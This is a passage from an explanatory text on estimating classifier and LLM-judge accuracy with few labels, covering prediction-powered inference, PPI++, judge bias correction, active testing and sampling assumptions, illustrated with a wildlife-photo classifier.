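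Suppose the network's confidence averages 90% on the unlabelled winter pictures and 91% on a random labelled sample of them, of which it classifies 80% correctly. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 11 points on the sample, so the estimated accuracy on the unlabelled pictures is 90% − 11% = 79%. This is slightly below 80% because the network happened to be more confident on the labelled sample than on the unlabelled pictures.

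Prediction-powered inference uses the same arithmetic as DoC but measures overconfidence on the target instead of the source. If the average confidence on winter pictures is m and the accuracy is a, the expected value of the estimate is m − (m − a) = a. Because m cancels, the network does not have to be calibrated. The score could also be the share of other networks that agree with the prediction, and the estimate would be unbiased even if all the networks shared their mistakes.

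The quality of the score affects only the width of the interval. With n labelled and N unlabelled pictures, the approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N).

Here f is the confidence, Y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and each σ² is a variance. With labels alone, the interval extends 1.96 √(σ²_Y/n) on either side of the estimate. If confidence tends to be higher when the network is right, f − Y varies less than Y and the interval shrinks. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, using it only adds noise.

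To avoid that loss, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the confidence a weight λ:

estimated accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ(average unlabelled confidence − average labelled confidence).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 uses only the labels. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, because the two averages have the same expected value. The evaluator can therefore choose the weight that gives the narrowest interval. In large samples, this interval is never wider than the one from labels alone. The table gives the intervals for 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled pictures, with an accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 0.14 in confidence.

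| Correlation between confidence and being right | Labels alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±5.5 points | ±5.9 | ±5.5 |
| 0.5 | ±5.5 points | ±4.9 | ±4.8 |
| 0.8 | ±5.5 points | ±4.2 | ±3.4 |

The gain is modest unless confidence predicts individual mistakes well. With the best weight, a very large unlabelled set and a correlation of ρ between confidence and correctness, n labels give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give alone. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels are equivalent to about 267.

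The idea is older than machine learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues trace the estimator for an average to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics, which adjusts a survey's estimate using information already available about the whole population.

### Language models as graders

Many evaluators now have a language model grade another model's answers and report the share it accepts as the accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual choice between an imprecise estimate from a few human grades and a biased one from many model grades. Prediction-powered inference addresses this by using the judge's grades in place of confidence and correcting the estimate with human grades on a random sample.

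The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments that compare conditions using uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one condition looks statistically significant. Arawjo also gives an example in which a researcher who relied on a real judge's "substantial agreement" with humans would have published a false result.

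The correction has limits too. Arawjo recommends using a judge when the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By the formula above, each human label is then worth at most 1.67 labels at the first threshold and 1.25 at the second. The estimated weight λ becomes unstable with few labels, so Arawjo's software adjusts it, and reports no statistics below 15 human labels.

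The human grades also have to concern the model under evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines a tempting way to save labels, which is to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct its scores for another. The correction is

accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and specificity the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge accepts 80% of right answers from both, but rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more persuasive. It therefore accepts 60% of A's answers and 62% of B's. If we correct both scores with the rates measured on A, we get 60% for A and 64% for B, which ranks the worse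 model first. With B's own rates, the formula gives the correct 55%.

Fiedler found such a reversal with real answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With the same judge, it was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A small denominator also magnifies errors in the measured rates. This is less of a problem for the conservation group, because they can use a picture whose species is known to mark any network's prediction. For open-ended answers, people have to grade each model's answers separately.

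### Choosing what to label

Items can be sampled at random with unequal chances of selection. Active testing concentrates labels on items where the network's mistakes are likely or uncertain, then corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each labelled item by one over its probability of selection. This correction comes from the statistics of missing data, which Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) connect to prediction-powered inference in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*.

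Suppose the network has low confidence on 2,000 of 10,000 winter pictures and high confidence on the other 8,000. The group labels 100 random pictures from each set and finds 40 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. The raw error rate in the labelled sample is 22.5%, which is too high because difficult pictures are overrepresented. Each labelled picture in the first set stands for 20 pictures and each one in the second for 80, so the estimated error is

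0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

The 95% interval is about ±3.9 points, compared with ±4.5 for 200 pictures chosen with equal probability. Labelling only the low-confidence pictures would find more mistakes per label but would miss confident mistakes, such as white stoats labelled as hares, so every picture needs some chance of being chosen.

Chang and Zhang calculate how many labels are needed to check what a screening system has missed. Suppose AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Without reading any of the other 800, nobody can say whether the reviewers found all the acceptable papers or only 13% of them (120 of 920). To estimate the missed papers as a share of all 1,000 to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

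0.8² × ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²),

or 473 papers. The factor 0.8² appears because the unread papers make up only 80% of the collection, so an error of 6.25 points in their acceptable share shifts the final figure by only 5.

An exact calculation lowers the number of labels needed to 192, because each paper is either acceptable or not, and because sampling without replacement from only 800 papers leaves fewer of them unknown. The number does not depend on how many AI reviewers there are or how their mistakes are related. Labelling 192 pictures sampled the same way from a fixed batch of 800 would also be enough to estimate a classifier's error on that batch to within 6.25 percentage points.

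### What the sample still assumes

These methods work only if the pictures to be labelled are selected at random or with known probabilities. Suppose volunteers label only clear pictures, which make up 70% of the winter set. The network has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 93% on clear pictures, and 0.75 and 50% on blurred ones, so its overall confidence is 0.89 and its overall accuracy is 80%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 2 points of overconfidence found on clear pictures and report 87%. More labels from the same volunteers would only narrow the interval around this wrong figure. Zou and colleagues can adjust for such differences if the covariate shift assumption holds and some pictures of every kind are labelled.

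The group must not train on the labelled sample, because the network may then appear well calibrated on these pictures but not on others, which would make the correction too small.

Labels can also be wrong. The group measures how often its network disagrees with its labellers, so the triangle inequality applies with the labellers as the second classifier. If the labellers are wrong on at most 2% of pictures, the network's true error is within 2 percentage points of its measured error, apart from sampling error. The network usually looks worse than it is when it and the labellers make different mistakes, but shared mistakes make it look better, for example if the labellers also take white stoats for hares. Having more people label the same pictures helps only if they don't all make that mistake.

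Finally, the target must not change after the group labels its sample. If the group labels pictures in January and applies the resulting correction to confidence scores from March, it is using DoC again, with January as the source. It needs labels from March to check whether the correction still holds.
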